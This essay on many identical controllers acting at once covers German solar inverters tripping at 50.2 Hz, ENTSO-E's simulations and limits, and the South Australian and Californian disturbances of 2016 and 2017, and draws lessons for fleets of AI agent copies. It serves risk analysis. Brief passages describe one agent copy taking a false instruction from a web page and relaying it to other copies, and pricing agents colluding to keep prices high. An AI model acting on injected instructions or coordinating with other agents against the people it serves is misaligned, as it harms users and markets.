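# Identical controllers acting at once: lessons from solar inverter disconnections for fleets of AI agents

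## How many identical controllers come to act at once

A controller is a device or program that reads a signal and acts on it by a rule. Examples include a thermostat, the protection electronics of a rooftop solar system, and an AI agent that places orders for a shop. Designers mostly think about controllers one at a time, but manufacturers sell the same design by the hundred thousand. Units in service that share a design, a setting or a model form a fleet. When one signal reaches a whole fleet, every unit can respond in the same second, and a response that is harmless in one unit can endanger the system they all depend on.

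Europe's electricity grid ran into this problem with solar power around 2011. Its engineers were dealing with a single signal, a known threshold and a known limit. All three are harder to identify for AI agents, so the grid is the easier case to start with.

### One frequency for a whole continent

Alternating current cycles 50 times a second in Europe (50 hertz, or Hz) and 60 times in North America. The spinning generators in power stations set this frequency, and on an interconnected grid they all turn in synchrony. The Continental European grid stretches from Portugal to Poland and from Denmark to Turkey. It supplies a load of 220 to 440 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is a million kilowatts), according to *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025*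 (2026) also includes the Baltic states, which joined in February 2025. Apart from effects that die out within a few seconds, the frequency is the same everywhere on this grid.

The grid's frequency changes when supply and demand differ. If a large consumer disconnects, the surplus energy speeds up the grid's spinning machines and the frequency rises. If a power station fails, the machines slow down and the frequency falls. Their inertia slows the change. Fast reserves, which typically act within 30 seconds, then stop it somewhat off 50 Hz, and slower reserves bring the frequency back. The movements are small. According to ENTSO-E, the frequency stayed between 49.945 and 50.052 Hz 98% of the time in 2025. When the grid suddenly lost about 2 GW of load on 4 July 2012, the frequency rose by only 0.08 Hz before settling at a deviation of about 0.06 Hz.

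Here, a system's reserve means the largest sudden change it can absorb without failing. For Continental Europe this is about 3 GW, the loss of two nuclear units that fail together because they share a connection point. *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025) sets out a rule for sizing the fast reserve that starts from the same figure. Operators simulate at least 200 years of operation and add 100 MW at a time until a shortfall occurs no more than once in 20 years. ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019) has included the rule since December 2025. National obligations for 2025 add up to about 3.16 GW.

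The rule lists three sources of imbalance: outages of grid elements, regular swings around the change of the hour, and unusually long deviations. It does not explicitly list a fleet of small generators disconnecting together because they share a setting. If a loss of generation exceeds the reserves and the frequency falls to 49 Hz, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers to protect the rest of the grid.

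### A safety rule that was sound for one unit

Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter turns into alternating current in step with the grid. Batteries and many wind turbines also feed in through inverters. Most of the small units connect to local networks that planners designed to carry power in one direction, to consumers.

Generators on such a network create a new hazard for planners. If a switch cuts a street off from the grid while its rooftop solar panels keep producing, the street becomes an island, a separate piece of network that is still live. *A Primer on the Unintentional Islanding Protection Requirement in IEEE Std 1547-2018* (Narang, Gonzalez and Ingram, 2022) describes the dangers. A line worker may touch a wire, believing it is dead. Appliances may be damaged, because the inverters may be unable to hold voltage and frequency steady on their own. A switch that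 recloses automatically may also reconnect the island to the grid when the two are out of step. The American standard therefore requires a small generator to detect an island and disconnect within two seconds, after which it stays off for five minutes by default.

An inverter measures voltage and frequency only at its own terminals, so it has to infer from these whether a switch down the road has cut its street off from the grid. The simplest method uses frequency. Supply and demand on a single street almost never match, so the frequency soon drifts once the street is isolated. The designer therefore picks a narrow band around 50 Hz and has the inverter disconnect as soon as the reading leaves it. The value at which it disconnects is its trip threshold. (Modern inverters also use active methods, in which they disturb the network slightly and disconnect if it responds too strongly, which indicates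 a small island rather than a continental grid.) European thresholds for small units lay between 50.2 and 50.5 Hz on the upper side and between 49.5 and 49.8 Hz on the lower. Units on the transmission grid must stay connected from 47.5 to 51.5 Hz.

For one unit this is good engineering, even though the danger it guards against was never large. A false alarm loses only a few kilowatts for a few minutes, while a missed island could kill someone. An island lasts only if local generation matches local load almost exactly when the switch opens. Narang and colleagues cite a 2002 study that put the added risk of electric shock near one in a billion per person per year, against an existing risk near one in a million. They also point out that the research is two decades old and may not cover dangers to the public, such as fallen lines.

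When an inverter reads 50.2 Hz, its street may have become an island, or the whole continent may be at that frequency. Frequency alone cannot distinguish the two cases. If the whole continent is at 50.2 Hz, every inverter with that threshold disconnects at the same time, as if its own street were an island. ENTSO-E warned that a uniform threshold on a large number of units could jeopardize the entire interconnected system. Germany's economics ministry, BMWi, said that about 9 GW of German solar capacity could shut down abruptly at 50.2 Hz, against a reserve of 3 GW.

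The inverters responded in the right direction, since a grid with surplus power needs less generation, but the amount was wrong. That amount depends on the whole fleet, not on any single inverter, so certification was unlikely to catch the problem. In the American procedure, a laboratory tests one unit and the result holds for other units of the same design. The test can show that the unit disconnects from an island in time, but it doesn't measure how much generation the grid loses when a million units disconnect at once.

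### AI agents and their copies

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a language model, together with software that lets it take actions such as sending messages, running programs, and buying and selling. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) distinguish agents, which take consequential actions, from models that only produce predictions. A copy is one running instance of an agent that shares its model, and usually its instructions and tools, with other instances. An operator can start thousands of copies in an afternoon.

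Two inverters with the same settings on the same grid receive nearly the same input all day, whereas two copies of an agent work on different tasks for different people and usually do different things. This makes it easy to overlook that some condition could make all the copies change their behaviour at once. A condition that makes a controller change its behaviour is called a trigger, and a copy can have three kinds.

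One reason identical AI agents act at once is a written rule in the software around the model, such as an instruction to retry a failed request after 30 seconds or to cancel all open orders when a price drops by 5%. Of the possible reasons, this is the most similar to an inverter's trip threshold, and anyone with access to the code can read the rule.

Identical models can also act at once because training has given them the same tendency to react to a certain input in a certain way, though no line of code records it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, attributes correlated errors to learned assumptions that the models share, and considers these harder to observe than the shared heuristics of older trading programs. Models in different fleets can share such assumptions too. In the study, two highly capable models from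 different companies made more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. Whether this holds outside financial markets is an open question.

The last kind is dependence on a shared service, such as the company that hosts the model or a common data feed. When the service fails or changes, the copies change with it, without needing to respond to anything. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a work on insuring AI, gives the example of a flaw at one of the three providers that together hold 80% of the market, which could quickly reach every application built on that provider's model. Abruptly withdrawing a widely used model would also change the risks of many businesses at once.

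Shared triggers should be treated separately from ordinary unreliability because they can stop a whole fleet at once. If 10,000 copies each have a 1% chance of stopping in a given hour, independently of one another, about 100 will stop, with a standard deviation of about 10, and an hour with 200 stoppages will practically never happen. If instead a single shared trigger occurs in 1% of hours and stops every copy, the average is still 100 an hour, but all 10,000 copies stop in one hour out of 100 on average and none stop in the others. Adding copies reduces the variation relative to fleet size when stoppages are independent, but not when they share a trigger. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that a shared model sets a minimum for the average loss in the worst cases, and that this minimum remains however large the fleet grows. Their numerical parameters are illustrative, so the size of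 the minimum in any real fleet is unknown.

### Four mechanisms that look alike from outside

Any of four mechanisms could make a thousand agents cancel their orders within the same minute, and the log of cancellations would look much the same in each case.

A common trigger is a single condition that sets off many controllers independently of one another. Inverters in Bavaria and Lombardy disconnect at 50.2 Hz without communicating, because they measure the same grid frequency.

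In a cascade, the action of some controllers creates the condition that sets off others. On Britain's separate grid, small generators checked for islands (sections cut off from the main grid) by measuring how fast the frequency changed. According to a 2013 warning on the website of NESO, the British system operator, a disturbance can change the frequency fast enough to trip some of these generators. Their loss is a further disturbance, and the process may continue until customers lose supply.

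Behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. For example, one copy might pick up a false instruction from a web page and repeat it in a message to a second copy, which acts on it and passes it on. This differs from a cascade, in which each later unit responds to its own trigger. Nagaraj and Lee model this spread as a separate channel of contagion, alongside the technical dependencies between agents.

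Finally, deliberate coordination requires agents to exchange messages, agree on a joint plan and carry it out, as two pricing agents might do to keep prices high. Similar conduct is poor evidence of such coordination because, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes, agents with overlapping training data and similar underlying models may arrive at similar strategies without collaborating.

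Simple interventions can tell these apart, at least in a test environment. If a copy isolated from the others still acts when it receives the signal, the trigger is within that copy. Blocking messages between copies stops spread and coordination, but not a common trigger. A cascade doesn't need messages either, because it runs through the surrounding system, and holding that system steady stops it. Real events can combine mechanisms. For example, a common trigger disconnects the first group of generators, and the loss drives the frequency to the next group's threshold.

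An operator who misunderstands why agents act at once is likely to choose the wrong remedy. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, dividing a fleet into separate segments affects how far contagion can spread, but not the floor that comes from the agents' shared model.

### When acting together does harm

Most joint action is harmless. Every evening, sunset removes far more than 3 GW of solar generation from a country's grid, but nobody loses power because the decline takes hours and operators have scheduled other plants to replace it. Joint action causes harm only when four conditions hold together.

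Four conditions must hold for identical units to overwhelm a system by acting at once. First, the units must share a trigger. Second, the signal must reach many of them; a fault on one street sets off only the inverters on that street. Third, their combined effect must exceed the reserve. That effect is roughly the number of units with the trigger, times the fraction that is running and receives the signal, times the effect of each unit. If each rooftop system delivers 5 kilowatts, losing 600,000 of them uses up Europe's 3 GW reserve. Fourth, there must be too little time to correct the error. In ENTSO-E's simulation of a mass disconnection at 50.2 Hz, the frequency fell to the lower thresholds within a few seconds, too fast for control rooms to phone each other.

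All four carry over to copies of an AI agent, though there is less to measure. The signal may be a headline, an error message or a price, because no single number like grid frequency reaches every copy. Someone also has to find the limit, because there is no single reserve. It might be the number of requests a payment service can handle per second, or the number of complaints a help desk can answer in a day.

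The conditions also set the order of work for a fleet operator. The operator first looks for shared triggers, including undocumented ones, because nobody can count the units that respond to an unknown trigger. The operator then counts the units that would act together on each trigger, compares the total with the reserve, and checks whether that first joint action would set off a second. For AI agents, much of this requires experiments, because learned triggers don't appear in any specification. The choice of remedy depends on the results. A gentler response reduces the combined effect, random delays allow more time to respond, and a mixture of designs reduces the number of units that share a trigger. The remedy must then reach units already in service, which required a government ordinance for German solar plants.

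## Counting what trips at one setting: Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

In the German solar case, a published standard specified the trigger, so engineers could start by estimating how much capacity would disconnect at 50.2 Hz. They also had to find out how much of that capacity might be producing at that moment and whether the grid could absorb the loss.

### A rule from 2005 and the fleet that grew under it

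A rule Germany introduced in 2005 and 2006 required every generator on the low-voltage network, which supplies homes and small businesses, to switch off immediately at 50.2 Hz. Jens Bömer of the consultancy Ecofys recounts in Fraunhofer IWES's conference volume *16. Kasseler Symposium Energie-Systemtechnik* (2011) that solar power was too small to matter to the grid when the rule was introduced. By October 2011 owners had connected about 12,700 MW of solar capacity to the low-voltage network under the rule. Bömer put the worst-case loss at about 9,000 MW.

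Nobody had to approve the total as it grew. ENTSO-E later assumed that panels deliver at most three quarters of their rated capacity at once. On that assumption, the possible loss passed 3,000 MW once about 4,000 MW of panels were installed.

After the European grid broke into three parts on 4 November 2006, the grid operators' association UCTE, ENTSO-E's predecessor, issued a general warning in early 2007. It recommended stricter requirements for generators on distribution grids, according to *European power blackout* (2007), a statement by the wind industry association EWEA. Germany nevertheless kept the 50.2 Hz rule for new units until April 2011.

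In November, pv magazine's *Study* (2010) reported that operators of distribution networks with a lot of solar power had told the consultancy Roland Berger they expected no fundamental problems for their networks. The president of the solar industry association BSW concluded that nobody need fear a "network collapse". The operators may well have been right about their own networks, but their answers had no bearing on the combined loss across all networks at once, because no local operator manages the continental frequency.

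Also in 2010, BSW, the four German transmission operators, the distribution operators and VDE FNN, which writes the connection rules, began working on the units already in service. Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart studied the problem for them. According to VDE FNN's slides on the results, *Studie zur 50,2Hz-Problematik* (2011), about 315,000 solar units needed new settings. Two federal ministries received the recommendations on 1 September 2011, as VDE FNN announced in a press release.

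### A hazard that engineers calculated but never saw

Nobody had seen German solar plants disconnect together. The evidence for this hazard was a calculation, so it's worth checking whether any real event has tested it.

Bömer noted that the frequency in Germany had risen above 50.2 Hz twice, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and the grid split of 2006. Neither event is evidence about solar panels. The Italian blackout began before the rule existed, at 3:01 in the morning (Berizzi, 2004, *The Italian 2003 blackout*), and the 2006 split came in the evening (UCTE, 2007, *Final Report on the disturbances of 4 November 2006*). In 2006, though, other generators did disconnect in bulk when the frequency moved. Slides from a Cambridge energy research group, EPRG (2024), give a peak of 51.4 Hz in the part of the grid with surplus power and report that 10.7 GW of generation tripped in the western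 part as the frequency fell.

The continental European grid split again on 8 January 2021, this time in daylight, at 14:05. The south-east had about 6 GW too much power and the north-west 6 GW too little. In the south-east the frequency rose to 50.6 Hz and then settled between 50.2 and 50.3 Hz, according to *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021*, a statement by the Polish grid operator PSE. Germany was in the north-west, where the frequency fell to 49.74 Hz, so it never reached the upper threshold of Germany's solar units. ENTSO-E's *CE SA Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) estimates that solar output at the time was 13 GW in the north-west and only 1 GW in the south-east.

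The split did test some other units. In the north-west, 620 MW of generation far from the separation line tripped because of incorrect settings, including 341 MW of small units with a threshold of 49.8 Hz. In the south-east, high frequency tripped 3,292 MW, of which 587 MW was small units on distribution grids. These disconnections removed part of the surplus there, and ENTSO-E credited them with keeping the frequency from rising further. The same response can be useful or dangerous, depending on how much generation disconnects relative to the surplus. Losing 3 GW from a surplus of 6 GW steadies the grid, whereas losing 9 GW when the surplus is 2 GW leaves a shortage of 7 GW.

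The German calculation will probably stay untested. Most of the country's solar units now reduce their output gradually above 50.2 Hz, according to *The challenge of solar peaks* (2025), an article by the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency. The calculation still had a reasonable basis, because operators knew the thresholds and, roughly, the capacity they had connected. They were less certain how the grid would respond in the seconds after the loss.

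### Counting capacity by threshold

ENTSO-E's 2014 study is the fullest public version of the count. It began with a questionnaire to transmission operators in 17 countries that together had more than 99% of the continent's wind and solar capacity. ENTSO-E asked how much capacity in each country would disconnect at each frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz, and sorted the answers into solar, wind and other sources such as small hydro plants and cogeneration.

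Before any retrofit, Germany had 14,500 MW of solar capacity and 950 MW of other generation set to disconnect at 50.2 Hz. France followed with 2,336 MW, Belgium with 1,340 MW and the Czech Republic with 1,216 MW. Germany accounted for 71% of the continental total of 21,882 MW.

The table groups capacity by threshold because the threshold determines which units disconnect together. A Belgian panel and a Portuguese cogeneration plant with the same setting belong in one column, even though they share no maker, owner or technology. One could make a similar table for copies of an AI agent, but only for triggers that are written rules.

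An inventory also covers only what its compilers think to ask about. The 2014 update added the "other" sources, and the capacity at risk grew. The transmission operators had not checked all their figures with the distribution operators, who are closer to the small units. ENTSO-E considered the totals good enough for its purpose. That is plausible when the capacity at risk is several times the limit, but less so for deciding whether a particular country has done enough.

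### From installed capacity to lost output

A disconnecting unit takes away only what it was producing. ENTSO-E therefore multiplied installed capacity by the share likely to be producing at once in a bad case, which it set at 75% for solar, 90% for wind and 80% for everything else. For any one threshold:

lost output = 0.75 × solar capacity + 0.90 × wind capacity + 0.80 × other capacity

For German solar alone, this gives 0.75 × 14,500 = 10,875 MW. Adding the other German units brings the total to 11,635 MW. The same sum over the whole continent comes to about 16,560 MW, more than five times the 3,000 MW design imbalance.

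The 75% figure may be too high, because small solar units don't all peak together. Some panels are dirty, damaged, shaded or facing away from the south. Bundesnetzagentur put German solar output on Easter Sunday 2025 at 39 GW, from an installed fleet of more than 100 GW. Negative prices gave owners of larger plants a reason to cut back that day, so the figure doesn't show the maximum, but it does suggest that 75% is pessimistic. A lower percentage would hardly change the German case, because with 14,500 MW at one threshold, the loss exceeds 3,000 MW as soon as the panels produce more than 21% of their rated capacity.

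Confusing capacity with output causes larger errors. The 315,000 units on VDE FNN's list had an installed capacity of about 9 GW. Bömer's estimate of the output that could disappear is also 9 GW, but VDE FNN's figure is for capacity and excludes units of 10 kilowatts or less. Michael Döring, also of Ecofys, later wrote that up to about 14 GW could disconnect. That is close to the installed capacity in ENTSO-E's inventory, and output at 75% of that capacity would be nearer 11 GW.

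The other risk is double counting, because many units have both an upper and a lower threshold and so appear in the inventory twice. A unit that has already disconnected at 50.2 Hz can't disconnect again when the frequency falls to 49.8 Hz. In ENTSO-E's bad case, the units with a threshold of 49.8 Hz were producing 1,785 MW, but only 142 MW of that was still connected after a mass disconnection at 50.2 Hz.

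### From one loss to the next

Comparing the loss with 3,000 MW shows that there is a problem, but not how it would unfold. The disconnection follows a surplus, which cancels part of the loss. But the whole loss arrives before the reserves can respond fully, which makes the problem worse. ENTSO-E built a simulation of the continental frequency to account for both effects, and checked it against measurements from real disturbances.

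The frequency first has to rise to 50.2 Hz. ENTSO-E assumed an initial loss of 2,000 MW of load, which happens if the cable from France to Great Britain fails while exporting at full power. If the frequency starts at exactly 50 Hz, this loss carries practically no risk of raising it to 50.2 Hz. If it starts at 50.05 Hz, the risk appears only when demand is very low, around 220 GW. If it starts at 50.1 Hz, the risk is real even at a typical demand of 360 GW.

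A start at 50.1 Hz was plausible. The grid ran at about that frequency at midday on 4 May 2012 without any fault, although engineers had assumed that such high values were unlikely around midday, when solar output peaks. The frequency was more than 0.075 Hz away from 50 Hz for 36.6 hours in 2012, up from 28.5 hours in 2011. Bömer expected growth in electricity trading to enlarge the frequency swings at the change of the hour and bring them closer to the threshold.

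ENTSO-E's main run combines these conditions. Demand is 220 GW, so few large machines are spinning and the frequency moves quickly. The grid starts at 50.1 Hz and loses 2,000 MW of load. The run uses the fleet ENTSO-E expected after the German and Italian retrofits, including a still unconfirmed German retrofit of wind, biomass and cogeneration units. That fleet still had 6,657 MW of solar, 415 MW of wind and 1,109 MW of other capacity set to disconnect at 50.2 Hz. Applying the shares above gives 6,253 MW of output.

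When the frequency crosses 50.2 Hz, those 6,253 MW disconnect. The surplus becomes a shortage, and within a few seconds the frequency falls through 49.8, 49.7 and 49.6 Hz, where units set to disconnect at those levels remove another 717 MW. A much larger group disconnects at 49.5 Hz. The study gives this loss as 6,158 MW in its text and 5,288 MW in its graph. According to the inventory, at most 5,615 MW can disconnect at that threshold, even before subtracting units that have already done so, so the graph's figure is the one to use. That brings the total loss of small generation to about 12,260 MW, and the frequency falls to 49 Hz, where automatic equipment cuts off customers.

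ENTSO-E then repeated the run with 4,500 MW disconnecting at 50.2 Hz. Another 142 MW disconnects at 49.8 Hz, and the frequency steadies just above 49.7 Hz, before the next group can trip. Reducing the initial loss by 1,753 MW therefore prevents more than 5,000 MW of later losses.

The same approach gave a limit for a fall in frequency that starts on its own. In these runs, the grid begins at 50 Hz and loses 3,000 MW of generation, which it should be able to survive without cutting anyone off.

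| Starting event and fleet | Lost at 50.2 Hz | at 49.8 Hz | at 49.7 Hz | at 49.6 Hz | at 49.5 Hz | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 MW of load lost, planned retrofits complete | 6,253 MW | 142 MW | 233 MW | 342 MW | 5,288 MW | Customers cut off |
| 2,000 MW of load lost, fleet at the proposed limit | 4,500 MW | 142 MW | none | none | none | Steadies just above 49.7 Hz |
| 3,000 MW of generation lost, planned retrofits complete | none | 1,785 MW | 233 MW | 342 MW | 5,615 MW | Customers cut off |
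| 3,000 MW of generation lost, fleet at the proposed limit | none | 86 MW | 170 MW | none | 2,093 MW | Nobody cut off |

All of this describes the grid after the planned retrofits. ENTSO-E concluded that before them, a mass disconnection on a sunny day would make the frequency fall too fast for the first stage of automatic customer cutoffs to stop. It also warned that even where the cutoffs work, large power stations might trip and the network might split during such a violent swing, neither of which the simulation can predict.

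Simulating the average frequency of a large grid works reasonably well. After the January 2021 split, ENTSO-E compared a simple model of this type with measurements and found a very good match in the south-east, but in the north-west the simulated frequency at first moved faster than the real one. An average leaves out local swings, and an inverter reacts to the frequency at its own terminals. *Mitigation Measures for Photovoltaics Retrofit* (Maslo and Kasembe, 2018) uses a model with many nodes to study how such swings affect the disconnection of solar units. The swings could matter near a threshold, since the frequency in the 4,500 MW run stays only just above 49.7 Hz.

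### A limit for the continent and a share for each country

ENTSO-E used these runs to set two limits for the continental grid. At most 4,500 MW of output (about 6,000 MW of installed capacity) may disconnect at 50.2 Hz, and at most 2,350 MW (about 3,000 MW installed) between 50 and 49 Hz.

The grid can lose 4,500 MW with a reserve of 3,000 MW largely because the loss first cancels the 2,000 MW surplus that pushed the frequency up. Subtracting that surplus leaves a shortage of 2,500 MW in the run that holds and about 4,250 MW in the run that fails. The limit is therefore specific to a loss that begins with a surplus and to a fleet whose next large group trips at 49.5 Hz. If many more units had 49.8 Hz as their only threshold, the amount that could safely trip at 50.2 Hz would be smaller.

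ENTSO-E divided the 4,500 MW among countries in proportion to the output each had at risk before any retrofit. Germany's share is 4,500 × 11,635 / 16,560, or about 3,160 MW. Counting from before the retrofits avoids penalizing countries that acted early. Every country with units at this threshold has to remove about 73% of the output it originally had at risk. Between 50 and 49 Hz the cut is about 94%, because the original fleet there was far larger, at 49,495 MW of installed capacity, with 27,200 MW of it in Germany, mostly wind, biomass and cogeneration.

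### Why ENTSO-E refused a cost-benefit test

ENTSO-E declined to estimate how likely a blackout was or what it would cost, though a government about to change the settings of several hundred thousand privately owned units might want to know both. It argued that engineers design the grid to withstand a fixed list of events, and the grid either withstands them or it doesn't. Similarly, a building needs emergency stairs however unlikely a fire may be. ENTSO-E considered the consequences of a continental blackout "not calculable" and reserved cost-benefit analysis for decisions where the costs on both sides are well defined, such as whether a new power line would be cheaper than running more expensive power stations.

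This reasoning has some merit. Nobody had seen the event, so there was no record from which to estimate its frequency. When the damage is enormous, a small error in a tiny probability can reverse the result. A fixed test is also easy to check and hard to argue away.

But the fixed list depends on judgments about probability, because somebody had to decide which events are rare enough to accept that customers may lose supply. ENTSO-E accepts this in exceptional cases, which it defined as the loss of 3 to 6 GW of generation; it classed smaller losses as normal. The main run also requires very low demand, strong sun, a start at 50.1 Hz and the failure of a large cable, all at once. ENTSO-E showed that each is realistic and called the risk of reaching the thresholds significant, but it didn't estimate how often they coincide. Its demand figures came from the third Wednesday of each month, so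 they leave out Sundays and most public holidays, when demand is low and solar output can be high.

The list can also leave out serious events. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed the large blackouts of the early 2000s and found that each began with something trivial, such as a branch touching a line, and grew because other things were wrong at the same time. The 2021 split produced an imbalance of about 6 GW in each half of the grid, twice the design figure.

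A rough cost-benefit test was possible even without a good estimate of the probability of a blackout. The 2011 study estimated that the German solar retrofit would cost €65 to €175 million. If a blackout costs €10 billion, to take an illustrative figure, a €175 million retrofit pays for itself by lowering the chance of one over the remaining life of the units by 1.75 percentage points. People can argue about whether that reduction is plausible without agreeing on an exact probability. European operators have since accepted the use of probabilities in a related decision, how much fast reserve to hold.

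The fixed test was good enough for deciding whether to act. German solar could exceed the design imbalance by a factor of more than three, and no reasonable change to the assumptions makes that safe. The test is a poorer guide to how far a retrofit should go. Changing small low-voltage units costs much more than changing larger medium-voltage ones, and ENTSO-E advised starting with the larger units to save money. Döring explained that the German study likewise exempted solar units of 10 kilowatts or less to keep the programme cost-effective. Cost was thus already a reason to leave some units alone, even though there was no estimate of what the remaining risk was worth.

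## Finding shared triggers that are missing from the records

An inventory like ENTSO-E's holds only the settings that someone has recorded and reported. In South Australia and California in 2016, and in Virginia in 2024, hundreds of megawatts disconnected within seconds because of triggers missing from the grid operators' records. Ordinary short circuits set off these triggers, and the grid's protection cleared each short circuit within about an eighth of a second.

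### South Australia: a counter missing from the models

On the afternoon of 28 September 2016, South Australia was using 1,826 MW. Wind farms supplied 883 MW, gas plants 330 MW, and two links from neighbouring Victoria 613 MW. Then a storm with tornadoes damaged three transmission lines. The Australian Energy Market Operator's (AEMO's) final report, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), lists five short circuits within a minute and a half. One recurred when a switch automatically reconnected the line, so there were six voltage dips.

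A wind turbine should ride through such a dip, which means it should keep operating instead of disconnecting. Turbines in South Australia enter a ride-through mode when the voltage falls below 80 to 90% of normal, depending on the model, and resume normal output once the voltage recovers. The turbines could withstand each dip that day. But most turbines also counted how often they had entered the mode in the past two minutes, and they stopped or disconnected once the count passed a preset limit.

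Five wind farms had a limit of two. Most of their turbines entered the mode for the third time at 16:18:08, and their output collapsed. Three others had a limit of five and stopped at 16:18:15, after the sixth dip. A ninth farm, Mt Millar, had no counter, but its ride-through mode cuts output to zero and restores it slowly. Together the nine farms lost 456 MW in less than seven seconds. The main link from Victoria made up the difference for another 0.7 seconds, until its protection disconnected it. That removed about 900 MW more, and the frequency fell too fast for the automatic customer cutoffs to keep power on for the rest, so the whole state, with 850,000 customers, lost power.

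| Wind farms | Ride-throughs allowed in two minutes | Ride-throughs that day | Output at 16:18:08 | Output at 16:18:15 | Limit after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett, Hallett Hill, North Brown Hill, The Bluff, Clements Gap | 2 | 3 | 226 MW | 28 MW | 6 at some, 15 to 19 at others |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | 6 | 191 MW | 0 MW | 20 |
| Mt Millar | no counter | 5 | 67 MW | 2 MW | no counter |
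| Waterloo | 10 | 6 | 97 MW | 71 MW, recovering | 10 |
| Canunda | 10 | 1 | 46 MW | 44 MW | 10 |
| Lake Bonney 2 and 3 | 10 | 0 | 172 MW | 156 MW | 10 |
| Lake Bonney 1 | unconfirmed | 0 | 78 MW | 79 MW | unconfirmed |

Waterloo provides the best evidence that the counter caused the disconnections. Its turbines entered ride-through mode six times, as often as those at Hornsdale and Snowtown, but stayed connected because their limit was ten. Canunda and Lake Bonney are weaker evidence because they are in the far south-east, where the voltage dips were shallower, so their counters hardly rose.

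The counters account for about 350 MW of the 456 MW lost. Mt Millar lost about 65 MW without a counter, and high wind and other protection caused the loss of roughly 40 MW. AEMO's simulations indicate that the state would have stayed connected to Victoria without the losses from repeated dips, even if high winds had removed another 200 MW.

AEMO had not known the counters existed. The simulation models that wind farm owners submit for approval left them out, and nobody had reported an earlier case. The approval studies would not have revealed the counters either. These studies usually examine the most severe faults, with the lowest voltage and the longest duration, but a turbine that survives the worst single dip can still stop at the third mild one because the counter has reached its limit.

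At least one wind farm operator was equally surprised. In InDaily's *Wind farms blindsided by "sleeping dog" shutdown system*, the energy researcher Dylan McConnell quotes the unnamed operator, who had not found the function in the alarm list or the descriptions. The operator planned to search the units for other undocumented code and concluded that "identical units with identical code" would have to count as a single credible contingency. A credible contingency is a loss that the grid operator considers reasonably possible and must be able to survive at any time.

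AEMO had made much the same decision before it knew the cause. On 3 October it began treating the loss of nine wind farms as one credible contingency, and it added a tenth the next morning. Until then, the largest loss of generation it had planned for in the state was about 260 MW, at the Lake Bonney farms. AEMO chose the ten farms by how they had behaved on 28 September because it had not yet identified a setting they shared. It limited their output accordingly and lifted the limit for each farm once it had accepted that farm's corrective action. AEMO also proposed a permanent procedure for what it calls "type" risk, in which a feature of one mass-produced model trips units at many sites, and suggested the aircraft industry as a possible guide.

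This order of work suits AI agents. If 2,000 copies stop together and nobody knows why, their operator can immediately plan for losing all 2,000 at once, and go back to treating them as separate only after finding and changing the trigger. Until then, some capacity will go unused.

The counters were there to protect the turbines, because repeated ride-throughs strain the drive train and heat the resistors. Owners told AEMO that they could raise the limits somewhat without damage, and they did. On 3 March 2017, three severe faults hit the state within two seconds, and all the running farms whose limit had previously been two stayed on. AEMO considers it likely that the old setting would have disconnected some or all of their turbines. Some farms now have a limit of six, the number of dips in the 2016 storm, which is enough for a repeat of that storm but not for one with more dips.

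### California: a false reading and a misread standard

Many solar plants in California were known to be set to disconnect if the grid frequency fell to 57 Hz. The setting looked harmless because 57 Hz is far below the normal 60 Hz.

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire caused 15 short circuits on high-voltage lines. The most damaging one lasted about 42 milliseconds and cut solar output by 1,178 MW, although no plant had lost its connection to the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces standards for the grid, investigated with the industry. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of the loss to inverters that measured a frequency below 57 Hz. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz.

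The error came from measuring frequency over too short a time. A short circuit can abruptly shift the grid's voltage wave within its cycle, which a very brief measurement registers as a change in frequency. Suppose the wave slips back by a twentieth of a cycle on a 60 Hz grid. A measurement over a single cycle would give 57 Hz, while one over five seconds would be off by only 0.01 Hz. These inverters disconnected after 10 milliseconds. Their manufacturer agreed to make them wait until a low reading had lasted five seconds.

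The 57 Hz figure came from one of NERC's own standards, which specifies how long a plant must stay connected at each frequency. For 57 Hz and below, the table for the western grid reads "instantaneous trip". NERC meant that a plant may disconnect at those frequencies if it has to protect its equipment, but many manufacturers believed that the standard required plants to disconnect.

A second standard, IEEE 1547, added to the confusion. It is the source of the American islanding rule for small generators and originally covered units of less than 10 MW on local networks. The electrical code requires solar developers to install certified inverters, and the certification tests refer to IEEE 1547. Many manufacturers therefore used its values as defaults, even in plants on the transmission grid, where disconnecting quickly does more harm than good.

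Most of the remaining loss, about 450 MW, came from inverters that stopped supplying current while the voltage was below 90% of normal and then took about two minutes to return to full output. Some manufacturers called this behaviour "ride-through" because the inverter stays electrically connected. A grid operator who asked whether such an inverter could ride through a voltage dip might therefore have been told, truthfully, that it could, even though it would stop supplying power.

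After the fire, NERC asked plant owners across North America about the frequency error. The *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (NERC and WECC, the coordinating body for the western grid, 2018) found that more than 6,200 MW was susceptible, 37% of the capacity owners reported. All the susceptible inverters came from one manufacturer. The pause at low voltage, by contrast, was common to most installed inverters, so buying from several manufacturers would not have removed it.

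The next large test came on 9 October 2017, when the Canyon 2 fire caused two short circuits near Los Angeles, a little over two minutes apart. By then the manufacturer had corrected more than 97% of its transmission-connected inverters in the area run by California's main grid operator, and no inverter tripped on frequency. The grid still lost 682 MW of solar output at the first fault and 937 MW at the second.

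This time, voltage spikes caused most of the inverter trips. In one recording, the voltage exceeded 120% of its normal peak for 1.3 milliseconds, less than a tenth of a cycle. The trip limits came from NERC's voltage table, which some owners again read as requiring inverters to disconnect when it only permitted them to, although NERC had tried to clarify this after the first fire. The limits were also meant for voltage averaged over a cycle, but the inverters compared them with individual samples. Some units then stayed off for an average of 81 minutes because they had registered a fault that someone had to reset by hand.

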